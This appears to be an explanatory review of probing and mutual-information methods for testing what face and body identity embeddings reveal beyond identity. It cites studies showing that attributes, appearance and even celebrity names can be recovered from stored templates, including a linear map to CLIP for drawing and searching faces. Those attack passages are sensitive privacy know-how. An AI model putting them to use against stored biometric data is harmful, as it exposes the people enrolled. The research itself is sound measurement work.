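# Do narrow training objectives limit what a neural network represents?

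## What it means for a network to represent something, and how this is tested

Engineers train a neural network by choosing an objective, usually a numerical penalty called a loss, and adjusting the network's weights until the penalty over a large set of examples is low. The objective can be very narrow. A face recognition network may learn from photographs labeled only with the person's name, and its loss then depends only on how well it tells those people apart. One view is that such a network learns little beyond what reduces its loss. The rival view is that it learns far more than the task needs, and that the extra information can be recovered from it. The answer matters for privacy, since border agencies and police forces store the outputs of these networks for millions of people. It also matters for a newer proposal in AI safety, to keep dangerous skills out of language models by leaving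 the relevant text out of their training.

The first answer is close to what designers of recognition systems aim for. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, described a Google system meant to place photographs of the same person close together regardless of lighting, pose and other imaging conditions. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, called the second answer overlearning, meaning that a network learns to recognise attributes that are not part of its training objective. They trained a small network to tell men from women in face photographs, then trained a second classifier to predict race from the first network's internal vectors. It was correct for 62% of test photographs, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1), so race was of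 little use for predicting gender.

Still, 62 against 43 is a modest gap. Whether it shows that the network "represents" race depends on what that word means.

### Encoders, embeddings and identity training

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input, such as a photo, into a vector of numbers called an embedding. A last layer, the classifier, turns the embedding into an answer. An identity embedding comes from training that places vectors of the same person close together. When a recognition system enrols someone, it stores that person's embedding, sometimes after a further transformation, as a template. The international standard for biometric terms, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), reserves "template" for features kept for reference, so a stored passport photo does not count as one. Practitioners use the term more loosely. For example, *State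 of the Art in Biometrics*, a slide deck by Grother, Ngan and Watson from the US standards agency NIST, treats template, embedding and feature vector as synonyms.

The most direct way to train an identity encoder is to have it name people. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, trained on up to 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, with one output per person. Each person *j* has a weight vector that the training adjusts along with the encoder and that ends up as a kind of centre for that person's photographs. Deng and colleagues scale the embedding and the centres to fixed lengths, so that only the angle θ between them matters. For one image of person *y* the loss is

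$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here *s* is a scale, set to 64, and *m* is the margin, set to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. This is ordinary classification with a margin added, so an image has to lie well inside its own person's region before the loss becomes small. After training, the engineers discard the classifier and keep the encoder, which produces 512 numbers for any face, including faces of people not in the training set.

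FaceNet is trained without a classifier. Each training example is a triplet: an anchor photo, a second photo of the same person, and a photo of someone else. The loss is zero when the squared distance from the anchor to the photo of someone else exceeds the squared distance from the anchor to the matching photo by at least 0.2.

Identity is the only attribute in either loss, with no term for age, pose or anything else, but neither loss forces all photographs of a person onto a single point. Schroff and colleagues preferred triplets partly because they let one person's faces spread over a surface in the embedding space. In ArcFace, the angle between an image and its own centre falls from about 90 degrees to about 30 during training, so the embeddings of one person's photographs can still differ considerably.

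Both permanent and transient attributes can be recovered from face embeddings, although identity training might be expected to preserve the permanent ones and weaken the transient ones. A permanent attribute, such as recorded gender or ancestry, is treated as fixed for each person. It has the same value in every photo of that person, so an encoder can use it to tell people apart without separating photos of the same person. A transient attribute, such as pose, glasses, age at capture or illness, varies between photos of one person, so an embedding dominated by it would place matching photos far apart.

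### Present, readable, used

The statement that an embedding represents glasses can mean any of three things: the vector contains information about glasses, a simple classifier can read that information from the vector, or the network uses the information, so that removing it would change the output. Papers often conflate these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

Presence has a precise meaning in information theory. The mutual information between an attribute *Y* and an embedding *Z* is the uncertainty about *Y* minus the uncertainty that remains once *Z* is known:

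$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

*H* is entropy, measured in bits. A theorem called the data processing inequality then limits what any encoder *E* can do with an input *X*:

$$I(Y;E(X)) \le I(Y;X)$$

An encoder cannot add information about the photo it receives. Training can make it discard some of the information in the photo, or rearrange the rest so that it is easier (or occasionally harder) to extract. Training also gives a network general information about faces, such as what beards look like, but it cannot make the embedding record a beard that is outside the frame.

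By this strict measure, an encoder may discard nothing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument about BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. If no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, then in principle each sentence can be recovered from its vectors, so the vectors contain all the information in the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which matters more for images. An ArcFace input of 112 by 112 pixels, in three colours of eight bits each, takes about 300,000 bits. Its embedding, at 32 bits per number, takes about 16,000, and FaceNet's takes only 1,024. Such an encoder must map some different pixel patterns to the same embedding. But 1,024 bits are more than enough to give every photograph ever taken its own code,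 so the size of the vector alone does not guarantee that any fact about a real photo is lost.

That makes bare presence a weak claim, and it moves the interest to how easily something can get the information out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a pile of intercepted, encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense the messages are full of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them. To a reader without the key they are noise. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family 𝒱 of predictors that the reader may use, for instance all linear classifiers, and define the usable information as

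$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the average log-loss of the best predictor in the family given no input, and the second is the average log-loss of the best predictor given *X*. If the family contains every possible function, the definition equals ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear functions with fixed Gaussian noise, the definition equals the R² of linear regression, up to a constant factor.

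Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, so processing data can increase it. Decrypting a message creates no information, but it raises the usable information for an ordinary reader from almost none to a substantial amount. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives the example of embeddings, which are easier to learn from than raw word counts although they contain nothing new. Similarly, an identity encoder could lose some of a photo's information about age and still make age far easier to read than it was in the pixels.

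### A probing experiment, step by step

The standard way to test whether an attribute can be read from a network's embeddings is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the frozen embeddings. (In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a "biometric probe" is the fresh sample that a system compares with its stored templates.) *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls the basic idea simple but is mostly about its limitations. How to interpret a probe's score depends on the details of the test, as *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) shows in a study of faces.

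The experimenters start with two encoders that others have already trained, one FaceNet and one ArcFace model. They run every photo through each encoder once and save the vectors. They then train the probe on these saved vectors, so its training cannot change the encoders.

Terhörst and colleagues took their labels from CelebA, which has over 200,000 celebrity photographs and 40 yes-or-no attributes, and Labeled Faces in the Wild, which has over 13,000 photographs and up to 73 attributes. A weakness of the second set is that its labels are scores from an earlier classifier. The team inspected sample images, set cut-offs by hand and dropped the uncertain scores between them, which removed 52% of the labels. The remaining labels are cleaner, but they are also likely to be the easier cases, which tends to make a probe look better than it is.

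The most important part of the design is the split between training and test data. Terhörst and colleagues put 70% of the data in one part and 30% in the other, with no person in both. An identity embedding places all photographs of one woman close together, so if they had split by photo, a probe could have learned her position, labeled it "female", and scored perfectly on her remaining photographs without finding anything that women's embeddings have in common. Testing on different people prevents this. Leakage likewise means how well the best available probe predicts an attribute for people it was not trained on.

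A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, so it divides the space with a flat surface. A nonlinear probe, typically a network with one or two hidden layers, can draw curved boundaries. Terhörst and colleagues used a nonlinear probe that predicts many attributes at once, and they tried a range of sizes. In most cases, changing the size moved an attribute's score by only one or two points.

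The last step is scoring, and plain accuracy misleads when one answer is rare. The test portion of Labeled Faces in the Wild has 50 photographs labelled as showing sunglasses and 3,631 labelled as not showing them, so a program that always answers "no sunglasses" is right 98.6% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two classes, is 50%.

### What to compare the score with

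A probe's accuracy of, say, 80% is informative only when compared with a baseline. The minimum baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the same answer, such as the 43% for race above. Beating it shows only that the vector is related to the attribute in some way.

Training a probe on the raw input tests the effect of training more directly. If a probe on the pixels also reaches 80%, the encoder has passed the information along without making it easier to read out. Pimentel and colleagues made a similar comparison for language, subtracting what a probe gets from a cruder representation from what it gets from the full one. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), BERT did better in only five of eleven languages than a representation that holds just the identity of each word. Without that baseline, a probe report would have credited BERT with grammatical information that mostly comes from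 word identity. An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights is also a useful baseline, because it shows how much information the architecture preserves before training.

Controls need to be designed for the specific confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success or failure from the internal states of two language models. Some positions in the sequence succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis scored higher than their shuffled-label counterparts, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, where chance is 0.5 and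 a perfect score is 1. Similarly, beards correlate with recorded gender in images of faces, so a probe for beards should be tested on men alone.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the best-known control. A strong probe might learn the task itself, using the embedding only to identify the word. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained the probe to predict it. The probe can do this only by memorizing which label goes with each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

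| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes are almost equally accurate on real labels. But the larger probe can also memorise random labels for nearly the whole vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy on real labels is weaker evidence of what the embedding represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents testing with random labels as the answer to the worry about probe capacity.

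For faces, the matching control would give each person a random label. If the same people appear in the training and test sets, a probe could score very well by memorizing each person's label. It can only score at chance on people it wasn't trained on, because their labels can't be predicted from the ones it learned. Splitting by person therefore already prevents much of the memorization that Hewitt and Liang needed a control task to detect, which is one reason to distrust any study of identity embeddings that splits by photo.

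Pimentel and colleagues argue against limiting how powerful a probe can be. In their view, a probe can only use information in the vector, so there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that contains the answer. They conclude that the strongest probe gives the best estimate of what the representation contains. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one, so the control does not measure the probe's capacity alone.

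Specifying the claim being tested resolves much of this dispute. Privacy tests should use the strongest probe available, because an attacker will. Testing whether training has arranged an attribute neatly requires a simple probe and a control. The largest probe is not always the strongest. In one comparison in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.560, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525 on the same network layer.

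### From accuracy to bits

A good score puts a floor under the mutual information, and the arithmetic is short. Take an attribute that half the people have, so that the uncertainty about it is exactly 1 bit, and a probe that is right 98% of the time on people it has not seen. The probe's answer is a function of the embedding, so by the data processing inequality the embedding holds at least as much information as the answer does. Anyone who knows the answer is missing only one fact, namely whether this was one of the 2% of errors. The uncertainty about that fact is at most

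$$h(0.02) = -0.02\log_2 0.02 - 0.98\log_2 0.98 \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}$$

So the embedding contains at least 1 − 0.14 ≈ 0.86 bits of the 1 bit available. This lower bound drops quickly as accuracy falls, to 0.53 bits at 90%, 0.19 at 75% and 0.03 at 60%.

At 50% accuracy the lower bound is zero, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative. So a failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent, although a successful one proves that it is present. Suppose an embedding contains two numbers, each independently +1 or −1 with equal odds, and a person wears glasses exactly when the two numbers agree. The two numbers together determine whether the person wears glasses, so the embedding contains the full bit of information. Yet a linear probe trained in the usual way predicts a 50% chance of glasses for everyone. A line placed by hand could classify three of the four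 combinations correctly, but never all four. A network with one small hidden layer can classify them all. In the terms of *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. Encryption is the extreme case, since every computationally feasible probe performs at chance while someone with the key can read everything.

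Terhörst and colleagues list three possible explanations for their classifier's failure on an attribute: the pattern does not exist, it is too complex for the model, or the data were too few or unsuitable. Their experiment cannot show which applies. This uncertainty matters especially when someone has deliberately tried to remove an attribute, because a removal method can make the classifier it was trained against fail while leaving the information readable to another classifier.

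One response is to estimate mutual information without going through accuracy. Pal, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AttriBE*, argue that probe accuracy shows only predictability and may miss nonlinear dependence. They studied encoders that recognise people by their bodies, using some 705,000 video frames and images of 2,077 people, and applied a technique called Mutual Information Neural Estimation. A small network *T* receives an embedding *z* and an attribute value *a* and returns a number. Training raises that number for true pairs and lowers it for pairs in which the attribute comes from a random other image. The result is a lower bound:

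$$I(Z;A) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[T(z,a)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\left[e^{T(z,a)}\right]$$

This handles continuous attributes such as body mass index without dividing them into classes. But *T* is a trained network of limited size, so it can miss a pattern just as a probe can. Xu and colleagues note that one related estimator cannot return more than the logarithm of its batch size, and that the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the quantity it estimates. A yes-or-no attribute can also yield at most 1 bit, while a continuous one has no such limit, so a higher estimate for body mass index than for recorded gender does not by itself mean that the encoder keeps a larger share of what the image shows. Comparing estimates for one attribute across the layers of one network is more reliable.

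### Testing whether the network uses it

None of this tests the third claim, that the network uses the information, because a probe can detect an attribute that doesn't affect the network's behaviour. To test for use, an experimenter has to remove the information and see whether the behaviour changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the directions it relied on from the embeddings. They repeated this until a new linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered embeddings to BERT's word-prediction layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word.

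Any damage to a vector can hurt performance, so they also deleted the same number of random directions and compared.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction, intact | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
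| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Part of speech clearly passes the test. Phrase starts fail it because deleting information about them did no harm, even though a probe detects them with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the same answer. Probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues examined, though six is a small sample.

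The dependency result, which the experimenters count as a success, looks less reliable. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. Even when the directions were chosen at random, word prediction fell to 12.3%. When the experimenters gave back the true labels and retrained the last layer, word prediction recovered to 97% for part of speech but only 74% for dependency, so the procedure had evidently removed other information as well.

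A null result is also limited, because the method removes only what a linear probe can find and tests only the effects downstream of the removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT might have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. The result also depends on the setting. When they hid the word to be predicted, as BERT's training does, deleting phrase starts lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions. The effect is tiny but no longer zero. Another risk is deleting too little. Removing a single direction is no test of necessity, according to the subtitle of *Refit the Probe*, and the phrase-start property took 36 directions to remove even though it has only two values.

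A face recognition system uses identity embeddings to accept or reject pairs of photographs, by checking whether the distance between the two vectors falls below a threshold. The true match rate is the share of same-person pairs it accepts, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs it accepts. A looser threshold raises both, so a true match rate is informative only at a stated false match rate. NIST uses the complement of the true match rate, the false non-match rate, which it estimates by comparing many pairs of images of the same person. In March 2026, for example, Biometric Update reported that an algorithm from the company Iris ID had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 on border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million, which is a true match rate of 98.9%. An amnesic test for faces would delete the directions that reveal glasses from every embedding, delete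 the same number of random directions from a second copy, and compare the two true match rates at the same false match rate. If both fell by the same amount, there would be no evidence that the system relied on glasses to tell people apart, even if a probe could detect glasses accurately.

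## What face and body identity embeddings reveal

By 2017, face recognition networks coped well with changes in pose, lighting and image quality. That year, in *Face and Image Representation in Deep CNN Features*, Parde, Castillo and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned to do this by discarding information about those things. They studied two networks, one producing embeddings of 320 numbers per face and the other 512, using 24,502 photographs and video frames of about 500 people. In each of 20 runs, they trained linear classifiers on 18,000 randomly chosen embeddings and tested them on the remaining 6,502.

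The classifiers recovered yaw, how far a head turns to the side, to within 8.1 degrees for one network and 8.6 for the other. They distinguished still photographs from video frames with 87.1% and 93.3% accuracy. They classified pitch, the tilt up or down, only as within 8 degrees of level or not, with 77.0% and 71.5% accuracy.

The yaw result is the most convincing. The same people appear in the training and test images, but knowing who someone is does not reveal the angle of a particular photo. The still-or-video score is more doubtful because frames from one video could be in both the training and test sets. Most heads in the collection are close to level, but the paper does not give the exact share, so 77% may be little better than always answering "level". The pose labels came from another network, Hyperface, so the 8-degree figure is the difference between two estimates.

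Parde and colleagues compared frontal and profile images of 38 people and found that the share of the 320 numbers that changed with viewpoint differed from person to person. They had expected the same numbers to change for everyone. For one person, 55% of the numbers changed. Only 2.5% did for George W. Bush, and just under 10% for the singer Bono, whose tinted sunglasses are easy to spot from any side.

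### 113 attributes in face templates

Terhörst and colleagues probed FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings for a wider set of 113 attributes, which they sorted into three classes. An attribute is "easily predictable" if balanced accuracy exceeds 90% over all test photos. It is "predictable" if accuracy exceeds 90% only on the half of the photos where the probe is most confident, and "hardly predictable" if it falls short there too. They measured confidence by running the probe 100 times on each embedding, with different units randomly switched off. Confidence is high when the average predicted probability is high and the runs agree.

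The result was 39 easily predictable attributes, 35 predictable and 39 hardly predictable. The often-quoted total of 74 includes the 35 that the probe predicts well only in the half of cases where it is most confident. For example, it scores 85.5% on "Young" over all CelebA photos and 96.4% over the confident half. Counting these attributes as predictable is reasonable for a privacy test, since an attacker can skip photos with uncertain predictions.

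The classes are also based on the scores for FaceNet, which are usually higher than those for ArcFace. On CelebA the gap is small, with 13 of the 40 attributes above 90% for FaceNet and 10 for ArcFace. On Labeled Faces in the Wild it is much larger. The label "Black" counts as easily predictable because FaceNet reaches 95.3%, while ArcFace reaches only 63.2%. This is poor evidence that ArcFace discards ancestry, because the same ArcFace model's score for recorded gender also drops, from 98.4% on CelebA to 83.9% on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The probe had far fewer training examples on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and Terhörst and colleagues expect that more data would raise the ArcFace scores.

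The researchers were surprised that the probe scored higher on hats and glasses than on facial features, because face recognition is supposed to ignore such accessories and rely on the shape of the face. With FaceNet on CelebA, the probe scored 97.3% for eyeglasses, 95.4% for hats, 93.0% for grey hair and 92.8% for lipstick, compared with 71.7% for a pointy nose, 66.5% for narrow eyes and 63.4% for an oval face. Blur and lighting were also hard to predict from the embeddings.

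### What the labels do to the scores

Some of this surprise comes from inconsistent labels. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA images. The two annotators disagreed on eyeglasses in 3 images, recorded gender in 23, narrow eyes in 394, an oval face in 466 and a pointy nose in 490. Coin flips would give about 500 disagreements. Even if an embedding recorded the exact shape of a nose, a probe would fail to predict labels this inconsistent. The ranking of attributes therefore partly reflects how well people agree about them. Of the 13 CelebA attributes that pass 90% with FaceNet, eight are among the twelve that the annotators labelled with at least 95% consistency.

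An open mouth is harder to detect from identity embeddings than glasses are, although both are transient. Whether a mouth is open is usually clear, since the annotators disagreed on only 17 images in 1,000. CelebA's own labels are less reliable, with about 21% wrong for one of the two values and about 2% for the other, so a perfect judge would score about 89% against them. The probe scored well below that, reaching 74.5% with FaceNet and 67.5% with ArcFace.

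Label errors can also raise a score. Wu and colleagues found that 57% of CelebA's "goatee" labels were wrong, against 1% of its "no goatee" labels. A probe that identified goatees perfectly would score only about 71% on such labels, but the actual probe scored 93.4%. It must have learned what the labelling company tended to call a goatee, which seems to include other short beards. The same is true of "bald", where a perfect probe would score about 78% and the actual one scored 95.7%.

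The choice of photographs also matters, because CelebA shows celebrities dressed for the camera, and few of the men wear lipstick. Among 10,136 CelebA photos that Wu and colleagues examined as duplicate pairs, 5,648 are labelled "female" and 4,882 "lipstick". If only women wore lipstick, a program that read only gender and answered "lipstick" for every woman would have a balanced accuracy of 92.7%, almost the same as the probe's 92.8%. The lipstick score is therefore no evidence that the embedding records lipstick. Testing the probe on women alone would show whether it does. Beards are also tied to gender, but less tightly. Answering "beard" for every man would give at most about 84% on the same photos, while the probe scored 92.1% with FaceNet. Guessing glasses or hats from gender alone would give less than 80% even if only one sex wore them, well below the probe's scores.

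The labels in Labeled Faces in the Wild came from a classifier and are even less accurate. *MAAD-Face* (2020) compared them with human judgements and found that most attributes were less than 80% accurate, with only 5 of 76 above 90%. CelebA's labels averaged 85%. A probe trained on a classifier's labels can score higher by reproducing the classifier's mistakes, because both start from the same pictures. Terhörst and colleagues also left out borderline faces, which helps explain scores such as 99.6% for "senior" with FaceNet.

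### How attributes shape the space

A probe can detect an attribute that hardly affects where the embeddings lie. One way to test whether an attribute has a larger effect is to cluster the embeddings without using labels. *Metric Embedding Sub-discrimination Study* (Furlong, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021) used a standard algorithm to divide embeddings from a publicly available face model in the dlib library into two clusters. The clusters matched recorded gender for 99.3% of photos, skin tone for 99.3% and age group for 94.1%. In photos of a single person, they separated thick-framed glasses from no glasses with 97.2% accuracy, but they did not reliably separate emotions. However, the gender, skin tone and age tests each used just 100 photos, which the researchers had picked by hand to represent two contrasting groups.

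In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) examined five models, including FaceNet and two versions of ArcFace, on 1,965 people from CelebA with about 30 photos each. They worked at two scales, one of which was the distances between people. There, they took one photo per person and compared the distances between people with the same value of an attribute, such as two bald men, with the distances between people with different values. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

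The two distributions differed for a large majority of attributes, at a significance level of 0.001. The gaps were well below 1 for every attribute, so no attribute splits the space into separate clusters as identity does. Leroy and colleagues also measured how much each attribute varies between photos of the same person. Attributes that varied more tended to have less effect on distances between people, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.66 for the five models.

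This is closer to what the designers of face recognition would hope for than Terhörst and colleagues' ranking suggests. Permanent attributes such as recorded gender have the most effect on how the embeddings arrange people. A probe can very easily detect a transient attribute such as glasses even when it moves an embedding only a little, because the probe needs a consistent difference, not a large one.

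The second scale is the cloud of embeddings that belongs to one person. Here Leroy and colleagues needed photos that differ in a single respect, so they made more than 120,000 images of 40 synthetic people. They varied head angle, age, hair colour, illumination and expression with an image generator, and altered brightness, hue and image quality directly.

Their measure works like this. At each embedding *e* they find the direction in which it moves when attribute *a* changes slightly, and scale that direction to length 1, giving a vector *v*. They then compare it with the directions at neighbouring embeddings *e′* of the same person, no further away than a distance ε:

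$$\mathcal{E}_a(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - v_a(e)\cdot v_a(e')\,\right]$$

The "invariance energy" is 0 if turning the head always moves nearby embeddings in the same direction, about 1 if the directions are unrelated, and at most 2. The idea is that a network becomes invariant to an attribute by crumpling the space along it, like a sheet of paper, so that changing the attribute no longer moves neighbouring embeddings in the same direction.

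On this measure, FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace (a related face model) were most invariant to contrast and illumination and least invariant to head angle and age. FaceNet had lower energy than the other two for every attribute at every scale, which fits its higher probe scores. Leroy and colleagues checked the measure by fine-tuning ArcFace and AdaFace on synthetic faces in which only one attribute varied. Each attribute's energy rose most after the training that varied it.

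Scaling every direction to length 1 makes age comparable with hue, but it removes information about how far the embedding moves. Low energy is evidence of a consistent direction, which a linear probe could exploit, but it doesn't show whether the shift is large enough to affect recognition. The generator's controls are also imperfect, because making a face older may turn its hair grey.

### Turning an embedding back into a face

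In September 2026, Rubab, Tong and Ross showed in *Unmasking Face Embeddings* how much information an outsider can extract from face embeddings without any attribute labels. They ran the same photos through a face recognition encoder and through CLIP, a general model that places images and their captions in a common space. They then used least squares to fit a linear map from the face embeddings to the CLIP vectors, which took a few seconds on an ordinary processor. Image generators that accept CLIP vectors can then draw a face from the converted embedding.

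For the drawing test, they fitted the map on 3,500 photos of 350 celebrities and applied it to 1,500 photos of 150 others. They compared each drawn face with the original on seven yes-or-no attributes: gender, age band, glasses, beard, expression, hair shade and baldness. With four face encoders and two generators, the two faces agreed on 76% to 83% of the attributes. When the generator received the photo's own CLIP vector, agreement was 83% to 87%, the practical ceiling. Agreement was 58% to 63% with a random map, or with the raw face embedding and no map, which is about how often two unrelated faces agree. The fitted map closed 70% to 86% of the gap between the random map and the ceiling.

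A linear map cannot add information about a person, so whatever distinguishes these results from the baseline was in the face embedding. But the seven attributes are not independent evidence, because a generator whose input only roughly indicates an elderly man may well add grey hair, which elderly men often have. CLIP also assessed both faces, without human labels, and the generators take their input from larger versions of CLIP, so errors that the versions share would count as agreement.

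The drawn faces preserve appearance much better than identity. Two photos of the same person have an average similarity score of about 0.5, and photos of different people average 0.08. The drawn faces scored between 0.04 and 0.16 against their originals. Even faces drawn from the photos' own CLIP vectors scored only 0.10 to 0.17, so the generators cause much of the loss.

The same map lets someone search a collection of face embeddings using a description such as "a person wearing eyeglasses". Rubab and colleagues scored these searches by mean average precision, which is 1 when every matching face ranks above every non-matching one. On CelebA, the converted embeddings scored 0.46 to 0.56, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for CLIP's own vectors and 0.20 for randomly mapped embeddings. The attack is weaker if the attacker has to fit the map on a different kind of photo. When the map was fitted on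 CelebA and tested on another collection, the score for ArcFace fell from 0.73 to 0.37, compared with 0.28 for a random map. The score for a newer, transformer-based encoder fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

Rubab and colleagues also matched embeddings to names by choosing the name with the closest CLIP vector from a list of 500 celebrities. The match was correct 63.0% of the time for one transformer encoder and 16.7% for ArcFace, compared with 0.2% by chance. The method works because CLIP's training data paired those celebrities with their names. In a second collection, success ranged from 11.6% for people with one photo to 95.2% for people with more than 50, so results for celebrities are a poor guide to the risk for people who are rarely photographed.

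### Bodies

Body recognition networks identify people in images taken from too far away, or from the wrong side, for face recognition. They learn from identity labels in much the same way as face recognition networks. In *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025) trained four body recognition networks on 1.9 million images of 4,788 people from nine collections. Linear classifiers could use the embeddings to predict the hand-labelled gender of people left out of the classifiers' training. They could also predict whether someone was walking towards the camera or across its view, and which collection an image came from.

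Metz and colleagues also found that the networks had learned to recognise faces to some extent, although nobody had trained them on faces alone. Recognition improved when the researchers deleted the directions along which the embeddings varied most, so the largest differences between embeddings were evidently not the most useful ones for telling people apart.

In *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender*, Pal, Huang and Chellappa (2025) used the neural estimate of mutual information instead of the probe. They tested three transformer networks, SemReID, DC-Former and PFD, on the same 2,077 people as the later *AttriBE*. In the final layer, body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) had the highest estimate in all three networks, at 0.57 to 1.23 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Pitch followed at 0.27 to 0.50, recorded gender at 0.16 to 0.43, and yaw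 at 0.01 to 0.41.

The order changes with depth in the network. In PFD, the estimate for yaw rises from 0.54 nats in layer 2 to 0.76 in layer 6, then drops to 0.41 in layer 12, while BMI rises from 0.52 to 1.23 between layers 2 and 12. Training has a similar effect on the final layer. Between the first and eleventh passes through the training data, yaw in PFD falls from 0.71 to 0.41 and BMI rises from 0.99 to 1.23. In SemReID, yaw falls from 0.25 to almost nothing by the third pass. Gender changes less, falling from 0.49 to 0.43 in PFD.

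SemReID had the lowest estimates and recognised people best, with a true match rate of 54% at a false match rate of 1%, compared with 48% for PFD and 40% for DC-Former. So a network can recognise people better while carrying less of this extra information. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, though, and DC-Former carried less of it than PFD on all four attributes but recognised people less well by this measure.

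*AttriBE* also tests SemReID on 251 people filmed in visible light and three infrared bands, the longest of which records mainly body heat. The embeddings now encoded BMI and pitch about equally strongly, followed by yaw and age, with gender far behind. This order held in every band, whether the model was trained only on visible light or on infrared as well. Adding infrared to the training slightly weakened the encoding of yaw in the late layers for some bands. Unlike in the first set, the encoding of pose did not weaken towards the end of the network. Pal and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of poses, most of them nearly frontal.

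The infrared labels are rougher. Another program estimated the poses, and where it failed on thermal images, the team copied the angle from a short-wave infrared frame taken at the same moment. People's identities were also uncertain in 8% to 12% of the infrared frames.

### How far to trust the mutual information figures

Estimators of this kind are known to be erratic. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, found that existing ones violate basic properties of mutual information, including the data processing inequality. The estimates also depend heavily on sample size. In one test in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), the true value was 4 bits, and the best version of a related estimator returned 3.5 bits from 16,384 samples and 1.1 bits from 256. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive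 Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) argues that for some distributions the estimates vary widely whichever estimator one uses.

The body results show several signs of these problems. A network computes each layer from the one before, so the information about BMI in a whole layer cannot increase with depth. Yet the estimate for SemReID rises from 0.10 to 0.57 nats, either because BMI becomes easier for the estimator to find or because the information moves into the part of the layer that the researchers measured.

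The gender estimate can also be checked. A two-valued attribute has at most 0.69 nats, and SemReID's estimate is 0.16. If that were the true value, no probe could predict gender correctly more than about 77% of the time on equal numbers of men and women, so a simple linear probe that did better would prove the estimate too low. For identity in the infrared set, *AttriBE* reports 4 to 6 nats. The maximum for 251 people is 5.5, so the top of that range is impossible. The formula guarantees a lower bound only for exact averages, and averages over batches of 100 can be too high.

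The comparison between BMI and pose has a more basic flaw. Each person in the first set has one BMI value, so the 705,000 frames contain at most 2,077 independent examples of it. Neither paper describes holding out people for testing. An estimator that can identify a person from the embedding could learn that person's BMI, much as a probe can when the same people appear in training and test data. This shortcut is far less useful for pitch and yaw, which change from frame to frame. BMI might therefore have ranked first even if the networks had encoded nothing about body shape that generalizes to new people.

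Pal and colleagues advise caution in comparing attributes. Trends for a single attribute during training are more credible, particularly the decline of yaw. These measurements do not support the 2025 paper's conclusion that BMI is the most critical attribute for recognition, because nobody removed BMI to see whether recognition suffered.

### The main scores compared

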